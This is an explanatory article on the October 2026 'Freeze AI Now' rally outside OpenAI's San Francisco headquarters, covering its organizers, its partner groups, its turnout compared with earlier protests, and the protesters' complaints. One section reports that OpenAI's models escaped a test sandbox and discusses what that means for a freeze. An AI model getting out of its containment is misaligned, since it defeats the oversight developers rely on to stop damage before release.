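# The "Freeze AI Now" rally outside OpenAI in San Francisco, October 20, 2026

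## What happened outside OpenAI on October 20

On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a freeze on the development of artificial intelligence. The rally was part of a national walkout called by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that had launched that August. This account comes from *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), which Katie DeBenedetti wrote and Beth LaBerge photographed that day for KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster.

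### OpenAI, frontier models and the word "freeze"

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is one of a handful of developers of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. A model gets most of its abilities before release, in a training run, a long computation in which it learns from data. A model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a law about frontier models needs a more fixed test. Many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run.

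The walkout called for a freeze on developing more capable AI until the public and Congress have set rules. As worded, the freeze would apply to future models, not the ones people already use, so it would not in itself shut down ChatGPT.

Descriptions of the demand varied a little. DeBenedetti wrote in the opening sentence that the activists were asking for a "pause" so that the public and Congress could set guardrails for how companies develop AI and how people use it. The line under the headline described the demand as a freeze on "rapid" AI development, which a reader could take to mean a slowdown. The nonprofit Irreplaceable advertised the day on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI* with the slogan "Freeze AI Now", without the qualifier "rapid".

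The nuclear freeze movement used the word "freeze" in the early 1980s, when it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *Freeze AI!*, published in *The Nation* less than a month before the walkout, Lovely (2026) looked to that movement for lessons on how to tame AI. The parallel is loose, because the nuclear freeze movement wanted a mutual halt between rivals, while the walkout demanded a freeze in one country. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the demand as a "national freeze" with greater public oversight, which would not bind developers elsewhere.

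### The crowd and the signs

The San Francisco event was a rally. A walkout normally means that people leave work or class at a set time, but on October 20 the word also covered rallies. DeBenedetti describes the participants as Bay Area activists, so the event was not a walkout by OpenAI's staff.

Only KQED reported the figure of about two dozen. It is probably close, since a reporter can count a crowd of that size by eye. The turnout was small compared with July 11, when hundreds of people gathered in front of OpenAI's headquarters before marching to the offices of two competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* for the local news site *Mission Local*. The drop is weak evidence that local interest had faded, because the July march fell on a Saturday, while the October rally fell on a working Tuesday and was one of many events around the country.

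DeBenedetti quotes two signs. One read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", similar to the message on Irreplaceable's page, which called for "the people", not the chief executives of big technology companies, to determine the future of AI. The other read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which often use water to cool the computers.

Neither sign mentions the danger that AI might escape human control or kill people on a large scale, though Irreplaceable featured that fear prominently on the same page, with quotations from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The people outside OpenAI may still have shared it. A reporter chose these two signs from a crowd that may have carried many more, and someone holding a sign about water can also worry about other things.

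### The speakers

The two speakers KQED names are Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer with Irreplaceable who led the rally, and Max Blair, an organizer with a separate group, Stop the AI Race. LaBerge photographed both of them at the event.

Blair's group, Stop the AI Race, had protested at OpenAI before, with a different demand. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in March the group brought dozens of protesters to the three companies' offices. They asked the chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause, in which a company agrees to stop developing frontier models if every other major company credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the group's July march because of how this demand was structured. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), he praised its "elegance" and wrote that he would not have joined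 a march against AI in general.

The two demands put pressure on different people. A chief executive could promise a conditional pause tomorrow, and the company wouldn't have to do anything until its competitors made the same promise. The kind of freeze the walkout demanded doesn't require competitors to agree, but it does require something that can compel them, so the protesters appealed to Congress. Of the two, the conditional pause is the one that resembles the nuclear freeze, since both depend on rivals stopping together.

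Someone can consistently favor both a freeze and Stop the AI Race's own demand, and Irreplaceable listed Stop the AI Race among its partners for the day. Blair's appearance at the rally shows that the two groups were willing to share a platform, but not that Stop the AI Race had given up its demand.

### Where the rally took place

The KQED report probably names the wrong neighborhood for the protest. DeBenedetti places it outside "OpenAI's office in San Francisco's Bayview district", but the headline and LaBerge's captions place it outside OpenAI's headquarters, which is at 1455 3rd Street in Mission Bay, a few miles north of Bayview.

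The evidence for Mission Bay is good, and some of it comes from KQED itself. A photo caption in *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?*, a KQED article about shopping bots, describes Mayor Daniel Lurie speaking at the opening of OpenAI's new headquarters in Mission Bay on March 10, 2025. Hunter and Sloan both say the July march started there too. The route also fits, since Hunter photographed the marchers crossing the 4th Street Bridge, at the northern edge of Mission Bay, on their way from OpenAI to Anthropic. A march from Bayview would have started miles to the south.

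The rally most likely took place in Mission Bay, at the building where the July march began. OpenAI could have had a second office in Bayview, or moved its headquarters between July and October, but a report about a protest at the headquarters would probably have explained either one. A mix-up between two neighborhoods with "Bay" in their names is much more likely.

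## Who organised the walkout

### Irreplaceable

The rally at OpenAI was part of a nationwide day of protest that Irreplaceable organized less than three months after its launch. KQED describes the group's founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded 350.org, an international climate campaign, and has also worked for the American Civil Liberties Union and for Climate United, a nonprofit that finances clean energy projects.

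That biography appears in Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), a notice for a public conversation that Irreplaceable scheduled for September 23, during Climate Week in New York. The other listed speaker was Lovely, whose essay in *The Nation* came out two days later. The essay is probably best read as an ally's argument rather than an outsider's view of the campaign.

The notice also gives a reason for bringing climate and labor groups together over AI: "The environmental story and the labor story of AI are the same." According to the notice, the companies building enormous data centers are also telling workers that their jobs are about to disappear, and a handful of billionaires gain from both. Someone can accept this argument and still think that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, is science fiction.

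It is unclear who funds Irreplaceable. The group calls itself a "people-powered movement" on its home page and takes donations there through ActBlue, a payment platform that Democratic candidates and progressive groups use. The page lists no funders, so it is also unclear how much of the money comes from small donors.

### Three aims and a plan to 2030

Irreplaceable has three aims, which it calls "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". A say means that ordinary Americans, not companies, decide how and where AI gets used. A stake means an economy that works for everyone, not just for the big AI companies and their executives. A slowdown means preventing the development of AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival.

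"Slowdown" understates that last aim, which is to permanently ban a kind of system. Irreplaceable says more specifically on its careers page that it wants federal policy that prevents superintelligence posing existential risks. Such a ban could leave a lot of AI development alone. The freeze demanded at the walkout is broader but temporary.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* assigns one job to each year:

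- In 2026 the group builds its base. It wants to turn existing anger about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children into political power, and to bring in "millions of people".
- In 2027 it convenes a coalition. Workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders are to agree on a federal agenda with labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations.
- In 2028, a presidential election year, it presses every politician to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown.
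- In 2029 it pushes a new president and Congress to pass federal legislation in their first hundred days. Members of Congress who side with the AI companies can expect hundreds of angry people at their town halls.
- By January 1, 2030, binding regulations are on the books, including "a legal wall" against AI that puts humans and the planet at risk.

The last step looks rushed. The first hundred days of the next presidency end around the start of May 2029, about eight months before the deadline. Federal agencies often need more than a year to write a major regulation, so the date is realistic only if Congress writes the binding rules into the law itself or the agencies move unusually fast.

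### Why "now", if the law comes in 2029?

The plan does not use the word "freeze" or include any step for getting a halt through Congress before 2029. A freeze from the day of the walkout until the planned rules arrived would have lasted more than three years. Without one, the companies can keep building during that time.

The 2029 date is awkward for Irreplaceable, because its own walkout page suggests that the danger is close. The page quotes Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and has accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A law in 2029 may come too late if Coxon is right about the direction and the race is fast, but if 2029 is early enough, stopping this autumn is less urgent than the slogan implies.

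The two may be compatible if the group believes that a freeze is needed now but can't be won under the current president and Congress. Campaigns often demand more than they expect to get, and "Freeze AI Now" gives people something to sign and a reason to leave class. On this reading, the walkout was a way to recruit people in the plan's first year. The home page is consistent with this, since anyone who signs up there for text messages agrees to receive "voter contact" and requests for donations. But the walkout took place two weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, and the plan's entry for 2026 does not mention elections.

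The young organization had a five-year plan, but it may also have seen a chance to move faster in early September. All seven quotations on the walkout page date from September 3 to 14, when several AI researchers and executives publicly called for a slowdown or warned of disaster. The web address of the group's freeze petition contains the label "202609", which suggests that the group created the petition that month. This is a guess from the dates, and it is compatible with the recruiting explanation.

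Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partner groups, works to a similar timetable. It supports efforts to get safeguards from the current Congress and administration, but it sees the 2028 presidential primaries as a better opportunity, because candidates will still be working out their positions and volunteers can question them in person. It hopes the next president will take executive action in early 2029. Its longer-term goal is an international agreement barring any company or country from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

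### From a petition to a list of sites

On October 14, six days before the walkout, visitors to Irreplaceable's walkout page could sign the petition or sign up to walk out. The page listed no locations because the group was still confirming them, but it promised to tell people which one was nearest.

By October 16 the page had a map and a button for hosting a new walkout, which led to Mobilize, a website where campaigns list events and recruit volunteers. Irreplaceable supplied the date, the slogan and the sign-up system, and left much of the rest to local hosts. Boston 25 News, for example, named a separate group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, as the sponsor of the Boston event.

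Organizing this way is quick and cheap, but it makes the size of the day hard to predict. On October 16, Irreplaceable listed 22 sites in 12 states and Washington, DC, with the note "Details coming soon". Nineteen were college campuses, including the University of Arkansas and the University of Wisconsin, and the other three were community walkouts in Leesburg, Georgia; New Orleans; and Portland, Maine. All 22 had the same sign-up link. Some of these planned events may not have taken place.

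### The partner groups

Irreplaceable named 18 partner organizations on October 14. Two days later it named 22, having added Generation Common Good, New York Communities for Change, Campus Climate Network and the Center for Organizing.

Most of the 22 groups focused on issues other than AI. They included the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group; Climate Defenders; Food & Water Watch; and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The list also included Women's March and UltraViolet, which campaign for women's rights, and Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, which organize young people. National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, was the only national labor union, even though the nonprofit's founders include leaders of national unions.

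Nearly all the familiar names among the walkout's partners are progressive. Lovely recalls that the nuclear freeze won over retired admirals and balanced-budget hawks, and that a historian of the movement called the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". None of the walkout's partners is an obvious counterpart to any of these groups. Irreplaceable plans to recruit faith leaders, but not until 2027.

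Three of the partners work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI: Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race. Evitable describes its mission as organizing the public to confront "societal-scale risks of AI" and ending the race to superintelligence. These groups matter to the coalition because the other partners' complaints don't lead to a freeze by themselves. Limits on data centers could satisfy someone worried about water or electric bills, and laws that protect workers could satisfy someone worried about layoffs. The fear of losing control of AI is the main reason to stop making models more capable even if the data centers run on clean power and nobody loses a job.

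The climate and labor side has members, campus chapters and people who know how to run a campaign. Vael Gates, who founded Humans in Control in January 2026, handed it over on August 10 to Jon Warnow, who had helped organize the People's Climate March and worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. The group said in its announcement that its main work was now building a grassroots organization over several years, and that Warnow had much deeper experience of this. Warnow also co-founded the climate campaign 350.org, so two of its founders now lead separate organizations behind the walkout.

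The two organizations differ in how much they disclose about donors. Humans in Control accepts money from employees of frontier AI companies but refuses it from the companies' founders and top executives. That policy would matter for any group in this field because many of the people most worried about AI work for the companies building it.

How much each partner did for October 20 is unknown. The list shows which organizations were willing to endorse the day, but not whether they told their members to walk out or whether any members went.

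### Stop the AI Race

Stop the AI Race's contribution is easier to see, at least in San Francisco, where it provided one of the speakers. It had also protested outside OpenAI before. Its focus is much narrower than Irreplaceable's. It has no program on wages or electric bills, and its central demand, addressed to the chief executives of AI companies, is the conditional pause.

Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI safety researcher who became a filmmaker. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a version of the conditional pause. Trazzi was therefore campaigning for the idea before the 2026 protests, and well before Irreplaceable existed.

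Trazzi's approach needs few people because it depends on embarrassing a handful of executives who have said publicly that they worry about AI. Irreplaceable's approach needs many, since it aims to influence members of Congress, who respond to voters. A rally of two dozen can embarrass executives reasonably well, but it does very little to influence Congress unless similar rallies are happening in many other places.

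### October 20 outside San Francisco

It did happen elsewhere, on a similar scale. The largest turnouts that local reporters described were in the dozens.

| Place | What reporters found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, outside the State House | Dozens of people | Daily Hampshire Gazette |
| State University of New York (SUNY) at Purchase | Dozens of students | News 12 Westchester |
| Fordham University, New York City | A student walkout, with no separate count | News 12 Westchester |
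| San Francisco, outside OpenAI | About two dozen people | KQED |

Boston had the most ambitious plans. Organizers told Boston 25 News that they expected students from seven institutions, including MIT and Harvard, to leave class and gather outside the State House from 1 to 3 p.m. The day before, Adame (2026) reported in *‘It’s a black box’* for the public broadcaster GBH that professors also planned to take part.

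Dozens of people called for a freeze on frontier AI at Beacon Hill, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026). Even if "dozens" means 90 and all of them were students, that is an average of about 13 from each of the seven institutions. Some students may have walked out but stayed on campus, though the plan was for everyone to meet in one place.

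Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers union, was among the speakers in Boston. The union was not one of the 22 national partners, so the local organizers had found labor support of their own. The movement hopes to unite teachers and nurses with climate groups by 2027, and the union's support may help it more than another few dozen students would.

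In New York, students walked out at Fordham and at Purchase, north of the city. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of protesters at Purchase alone in its opening summary. The article itself mentions both campuses before saying the protest drew dozens, so the figure could cover the two together.

### How many places took part

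KQED put the total at "50 U.S. cities and college campuses", including Los Angeles, New York and Florida. That total combines cities and campuses, so it doesn't support the claim that the walkout reached 50 or more cities.

Irreplaceable's list from October 16 has five entries in the Boston area: Boston University, Northeastern, the University of Massachusetts Boston, MIT and Wellesley College. Boston 25 News described students from the same places converging on one rally. Depending on the method, the area counts as five sites, three municipalities or one event. The 22 sites on the full list were in 19 cities and towns.

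The figure of 50 places most likely came from the organizers, since a reporter in San Francisco could not have checked that many in one afternoon, and it may include planned events that did not take place. The number is plausible, though. On October 16, 22 sites were still waiting for details, none of them in California or New York. Protests certainly took place in both states, so Irreplaceable must have had other sites or added them in the last four days. But local reporters described only a handful of events in any detail.

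Some protests that day are hard to classify. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reports that students at San Diego State University called on the California State University system to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI. The date and the company match the San Francisco rally, but the demand is different. Cancelling the contract would not necessarily change how fast OpenAI develops new models, so the San Diego protest shouldn't count toward the walkout's total unless its organizers say it was part of the walkout.

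## Why the protest was held at OpenAI

Irreplaceable does not seem to have publicly explained why the San Francisco rally took place at OpenAI. The choice is a little odd, because the walkout directed its demand at Congress, and OpenAI couldn't grant a national freeze. OpenAI also wasn't the only company under criticism. Irreplaceable quotes Jacob Coxon's accusation about a race to self-improving superintelligence, which also covers Anthropic, a company headquartered in the same city.

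Organizers probably chose OpenAI for convenience. Most of the sites on Irreplaceable's list were campuses, where the students already were. In San Francisco, organizers needed a place that passers-by and reporters would immediately connect with AI, and OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot. Protesters also knew the building well, and Stop the AI Race, which supplied one of the speakers, had started its July march there. This is a guess, and one of the speakers may have given a different reason at the rally.

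Other protesters have had complaints about OpenAI in particular. Any of these complaints could have brought someone to the rally, but there is no evidence that they did.

### The Pentagon contract

In late February 2026 the Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over whether to change their contract to allow the department more uses of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the changes, saying they could lead to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department dropped Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own deal late on Friday, February 27, according to KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026). The deal covered the department's classified systems.

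The speed with which OpenAI accepted the government's terms offended people as much as the terms did. "It was scary how quickly they were fine with whatever the government wanted," a protester named Perrin Milliken said in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300 percent in response, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, went to the top of the app store, according to Futurism's *Against the Machine*.

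OpenAI responded that its contract rules out both uses that Anthropic had objected to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the department agreed with the company's principles on domestic surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. On Monday, March 2, OpenAI said it had amended the contract to add safeguards, as Local News Matters (2026) reported. By the end of the week, the company was reportedly negotiating for more safeguards.

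The two companies claimed to have similar limits, and the argument was about whether OpenAI's would hold. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's limits were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He later apologized for the tone and called the memo out of date. His opinion is weak evidence, since he runs a competitor that had just lost the contract. The amendments are a better reason for doubt. OpenAI changed the contract three days after announcing it, which concedes at least that the first version didn't reassure people, but doesn't prove that it would have allowed surveillance.

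At a conference that week, Altman also made a more general argument for selling AI to an elected government. He said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon the democratic process because some people dislike whoever is in charge, and added, "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies." Protesters used almost the same premise on October 20, when one carried a sign reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", but they were asking an elected government to restrain the companies.

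A freeze is a poor remedy for this complaint, because the Pentagon could keep using the models it already has. Keeping AI out of weapons would require cancelling the contract or passing a law on military use.

### Political spending

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Platformer reported in March that pro-AI committees had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as groups that favor regulation.

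This complaint is more directly relevant to the freeze than the Pentagon contract. Only Congress could impose the freeze, and the committees are spending money to influence who gets elected to it. Campaigners who hope to win over politicians with volunteers and town halls have reason to resent the committees.

Political spending isn't much of a reason to single out OpenAI, though. Meta planned to spend $65 million on the midterms, so the protesters could have gone to its headquarters in Menlo Park for the same reason. The donation also came from OpenAI's president rather than the company, although a protester could fairly doubt that the difference matters much.

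### The models that got out of a test environment

KQED's 2026 stories about OpenAI included "How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law". A sandbox is a closed environment in which developers test a model so that its actions can't affect anything outside. Developers need one because a model that can run programs may do damage by mistake or carry out a task in a way nobody intended.

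An escape of this kind supports the freeze in a way the other complaints don't, because a model that gets out during testing can cause trouble before it is released. Many proposals for regulating AI focus on what a company must do before releasing a model, and such rules would come too late to prevent this. The freeze would apply earlier, to development itself.

The incident could also justify a much weaker response than a freeze. If the sandbox was badly built, OpenAI should build a better one, and legislators could require that without halting development. Arguing for a freeze because the sandbox failed requires believing that containment will keep failing as models improve, or that the next failure could be too serious to learn from.

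### The California State University contract

On October 20, students in San Diego protested a contract under which California State University (CSU) pays OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. CSU's leaders want it to be the country's first AI-powered university system, according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). They signed the original $17 million deal in 2025 without competitive bids.

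According to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*, the university paid $15 million to cover 500,000 users from July 2025 to June 2026, or $30 each. The $39 million renewal costs $13 million a year for up to 675,000 users, or about $19 each per year. These figures support the university's statement that the price per subscriber has fallen. The cost per actual user is higher because some students and professors refuse to use the product.

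Faculty members have objected to AI's environmental harm, the false information that chatbots produce, and racial and gender bias. A petition to the system's chancellor, Action Network's *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, argues that ChatGPT Edu isn't educational technology because it is identical to the free version of ChatGPT except for its privacy and security features.

The university mainly argues that fairness requires giving every student access to good AI tools, not only those who can pay. If the petition's comparison with the free version is right, it is a decent reply, because every student can already use that version. The university also says that its AI advisory committee and all three of the committee's subcommittees unanimously recommended the renewal. That is some evidence of consultation, but weaker evidence of what students think, since a committee on generative AI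 probably attracts people who are interested in using it.

The San Diego demand is far easier to meet than the freeze. The university can cancel the contract each year if it gives notice, so it could meet the demand on its own without breaking the contract. The loss would have little effect on OpenAI. Its revenue was running at $25 billion a year by the end of February, according to Platformer, and $13 million is about 0.05% of that. The signs in San Diego also raised issues beyond the contract. A photo caption in Hyson's report describes "wide-reaching concerns" about AI.

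### Stop AI and the chained doors

Protesters were going to OpenAI's offices long before most of these complaints were made. Stop AI, a small Bay Area group, began blocking the doors in October 2024. Several of its members had lived together in a house in West Oakland. Co-founder Guido Reichstadter had moved there from Miami, leaving behind two teenage children, and co-founder Sam Kirchner had come from Seattle. Wynd Kaufmyn, who joined the blockades, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

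Stop AI's demand went further than the walkout's. The group wanted the government to immediately shut down OpenAI's effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted a shutdown rather than a halt until Congress wrote rules, because its members didn't think any rules could make such a system safe.

KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group’s Criminal Trial* reports that on Saturday, February 22, 2025, Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the headquarters' front doors and locked it. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat in front of the doors until police detained several of them. The offices were closed that day, according to the article, so the blockade can't have delayed much work.

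Stop AI kept returning to OpenAI while the charges were pending. In a press release headlined "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", Stop AI (2025) announced a two-hour peaceful protest at the same address for Friday, July 25, 2025. In early December, police arrested Reichstadter outside the building again, apparently for violating a judge's order to stay away from it. By then Kirchner had left the group.

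The defendants, who faced misdemeanor charges including trespassing, wanted a trial so they could publicize the danger of human extinction. They readily admitted that they had interfered with OpenAI's business. A member of their defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater, which made national news. Altman's lawyers tried to have the subpoena thrown out. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people had to consider the extinction threat from AI.

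The court postponed the trial from December 5 to January 29, 2026. On June 9, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn, then 68 (San Francisco District Attorney, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, 2026). It is unclear what happened to the charges against Reichstadter and Kirchner.

Kaufmyn's sentence included 14 days in jail, which she began serving at 69. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) overstates this, because Reichstadter had already been held without bond in the county jail in December. Kaufmyn may well be the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI.

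San Francisco District Attorney Jenkins said that the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That probably reads too much into the verdict. Kaufmyn had admitted the conduct, so the jury could convict her without forming any view on AI or on protest in general. The verdict therefore doesn't show that the jurors were unconvinced that AI could cause human extinction. Reichstadter had claimed a "right of necessity", meaning that a person may break a minor law to prevent a much greater harm. Courts usually accept that defense only if the harm is imminent and there is no reasonable legal alternative. The second condition is hard to meet for anyone who could have protested legally on the sidewalk.

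### Rallies and marches in 2026

Most of the later protesters held signs on the sidewalk. On Tuesday, March 3, 2026, four days after the Pentagon deal, the group QuitGPT held a rally outside the headquarters from 4 to 6 p.m. QuitGPT was promoting a boycott of ChatGPT to put pressure on OpenAI through its customers. Some protesters also pressured the staff, chanting "Quit your job!" and chalking it on the street as employees went in and out.

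The protesters agreed on little besides their dislike of the contract. A software engineer told Platformer that he cared most about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a retired teacher said he hated billionaires. David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the crowd that AI would kill everybody. Milliken, who works for a climate nonprofit, had been worrying about the water and electricity that data centers use, a concern similar to the complaint on one of the October signs. Many protesters used AI every day, and several were loyal Claude customers.

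Krueger said he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition", but Platformer's reporter doubted that the people there amounted to one. Irreplaceable has since tried to build something like the coalition Krueger described, with national partners and a common slogan. The mix of complaints is much the same, but the freeze gives the protesters a single demand. Someone who objects to the Pentagon contract and pays for Claude may not support a freeze that also applies to Anthropic.

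The marches by Stop the AI Race had a narrower purpose, and OpenAI was one of several stops. On Saturday, March 21, supporters marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On Saturday, July 11, they marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They visited several companies because the conditional pause they demanded would need agreement from people at all of them. The walkout had no such reason to visit more than one.

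Stop the AI Race did have a specific message for each chief executive. In its notice for the July march, the group recalled that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, and that Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if the race were only between the two of them. For OpenAI, it cited the company's 2018 charter, a statement of principles that commits OpenAI to stop competing if another developer gets closer to AGI.

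OpenAI's charter is a weaker precedent for a freeze than it sounds. OpenAI promised to stop competing only with a project that shared its values and took safety seriously, and to start helping that project. This would move the work to another company and perhaps speed it up. But the charter does show that OpenAI once accepted that a race could be dangerous enough to drop out of, and it is reasonable to remind the company of that outside its office.

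Some people who came in July had aims beyond the conditional pause. Hunter photographed a large orange "PAUSE AI" banner below the headquarters' sky bridge, and another reading "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE".

Students used a more disruptive tactic in Washington on August 10, when they occupied OpenAI's lobbying office for two hours and 13 of them had to be hauled out (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). A lobbying office is arguably a better place than the San Francisco headquarters to make a demand about legislation, since its staff deal with Congress.

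The broadest protest came three weeks before the walkout, on September 29, at DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. More than 15 groups rallied outside the entrance at Fort Mason, according to *2026 OpenAI 开发者日遭多个组织抗议* (杨, 2026), an item on the Chinese site DoNews that relays a report by The Verge. They included the local group Bay Resistance, the Tech Workers Coalition and the Service Employees International Union. Some protesters wore cardboard robot costumes and swung prop scythes. The groups mainly objected to the environmental effects of data centers and the concentration of power in the AI industry.

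This coalition is more like Irreplaceable's than like Stop AI or Stop the AI Race. But neither the SEIU nor the other two groups were among the walkout's national partners. People in the Bay Area who cared about data centers and corporate power had already had a chance to protest against OpenAI that month, at an event where the company's customers were walking past. That may have reduced attendance at the October rally.

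The protests continued after the walkout, with a march on Saturday, November 14.

### How the crowds compare

Four published figures for the small March 3 rally differ. Platformer counted about three dozen people, Business Insider's *I was at a QuitGPT protest* put the crowd at 40 to 50, and Futurism reported some fifty. The photographer Thomas Hunter, who later covered the July march, estimated around one hundred in a caption to *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026). The figures may differ without anyone having miscounted badly, because people come and go over two hours, and a reporter who counts heads at one moment gets a lower number than someone who estimates total attendance.

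Estimates for July 11 range from over 100 to about 400, and Hunter's "hundreds" better fits the upper part of that range.

| Date | Organizer | Place and tactic | Turnout | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat., Feb. 22, 2025 | Stop AI | Blockade of OpenAI's headquarters | Police detained several; no crowd count | KQED |
| Tue., March 3, 2026 | QuitGPT | Rally at OpenAI's headquarters | About 36 to 100 | Platformer, Business Insider, Futurism, Hunter |
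| Sat., March 21 | Stop the AI Race | March from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | Dozens, at Anthropic | Campbell |
| Sat., July 11 | Stop the AI Race | March from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind | "Hundreds" (other estimates: over 100 to about 400) | Hunter |
| Mon., Aug. 10 | Students | Sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office | 13 removed | Wilkins |
| Tue., Sept. 29 | More than 15 groups | Rally outside DevDay | No headcount | 杨 |
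| Tue., Oct. 20 | Irreplaceable | Rally at OpenAI's headquarters | About two dozen | KQED |

The October rally has the smallest crowd count of any rally or march in the table, but the significance of that depends on which event it is compared with. Observers of a single event in March gave counts that differed by a factor of nearly three, so a gap of that size between two events with different observers could be due entirely to how they counted. The counts of two dozen in October and three dozen in March are close enough to treat the crowds as similar in size.

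The July march was probably much larger than the October rally. The lowest estimate for July is about four times the October figure, and the highest is about seventeen times. Hunter estimated the crowd at both earlier events, which makes those two figures easier to compare, and reported around one hundred people in March and hundreds in July. On most counts, the March rally was also larger than October's.

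The day of the week explains part of this. Both Stop the AI Race marches were on Saturdays. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people came when supporters of the same cause rallied on Thursday morning, September 17, outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. The figure for October 20 was the same, which suggests that this movement can draw roughly two dozen people in San Francisco during working hours without a special reason to come.

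QuitGPT's March 3 rally was also on a Tuesday, which slightly weakens the weekday as an explanation for Irreplaceable's low turnout. But QuitGPT started at 4 p.m., when some people could come after work, and it was protesting a recent scandal. Irreplaceable had several weeks to advertise its protest day but no comparable news about OpenAI to connect it to. About 22 people came in San Francisco, although the event had 22 national partner organizations.

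The turnout is fair evidence of Irreplaceable's ability to bring people out in one city on one weekday, about two months after it began, but poor evidence of how many people in San Francisco want a freeze. Going to a rally takes an afternoon, and most people who agree with a demand never go to one. Even 400 people would have been a tiny fraction of the city, and a survey would be a much better way to find out what the rest thought.

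The size of a crowd also doesn't predict how much attention it gets. Stop AI made the national news with three defendants and a subpoena, and 13 students got coverage by refusing to leave an office. Both groups broke rules, which led to jail for at least one of them. A coalition that wants to recruit nurses, parents and teachers can't easily ask them to do the same, so it depends more on turnout than Stop AI did.

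## What the protesters said, and the evidence for it

The two signs KQED quoted in San Francisco were about the power of technology companies and about water. The warnings about jobs, electricity bills and human extinction come from Irreplaceable's national campaign. Organizers in Boston planned a similar mix of themes. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) lists the speakers' likely topics as jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety.

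### "We Didn't Elect Big Tech"

On its home page, Irreplaceable makes the argument behind this sign, which is that a handful of executives "in a few rooms in Northern California" are trying to decide the future of human civilization.

Taken literally, the complaint applies to every company, including carmakers, because the public doesn't elect any of them. It is stronger if AI affects people who never chose to buy it. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it, but she can't stop her employer from using it or opt out of an accident that spreads beyond the company responsible. Governments regulate polluting factories for much the same reason. So the sign is a decent argument for regulating AI, but not necessarily for a rule as strict as a freeze.

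Most Americans do think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in late September, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports almost the same overall share in a February survey. The warnings from AI researchers in early September therefore don't seem to have changed opinion about speed very much, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer.

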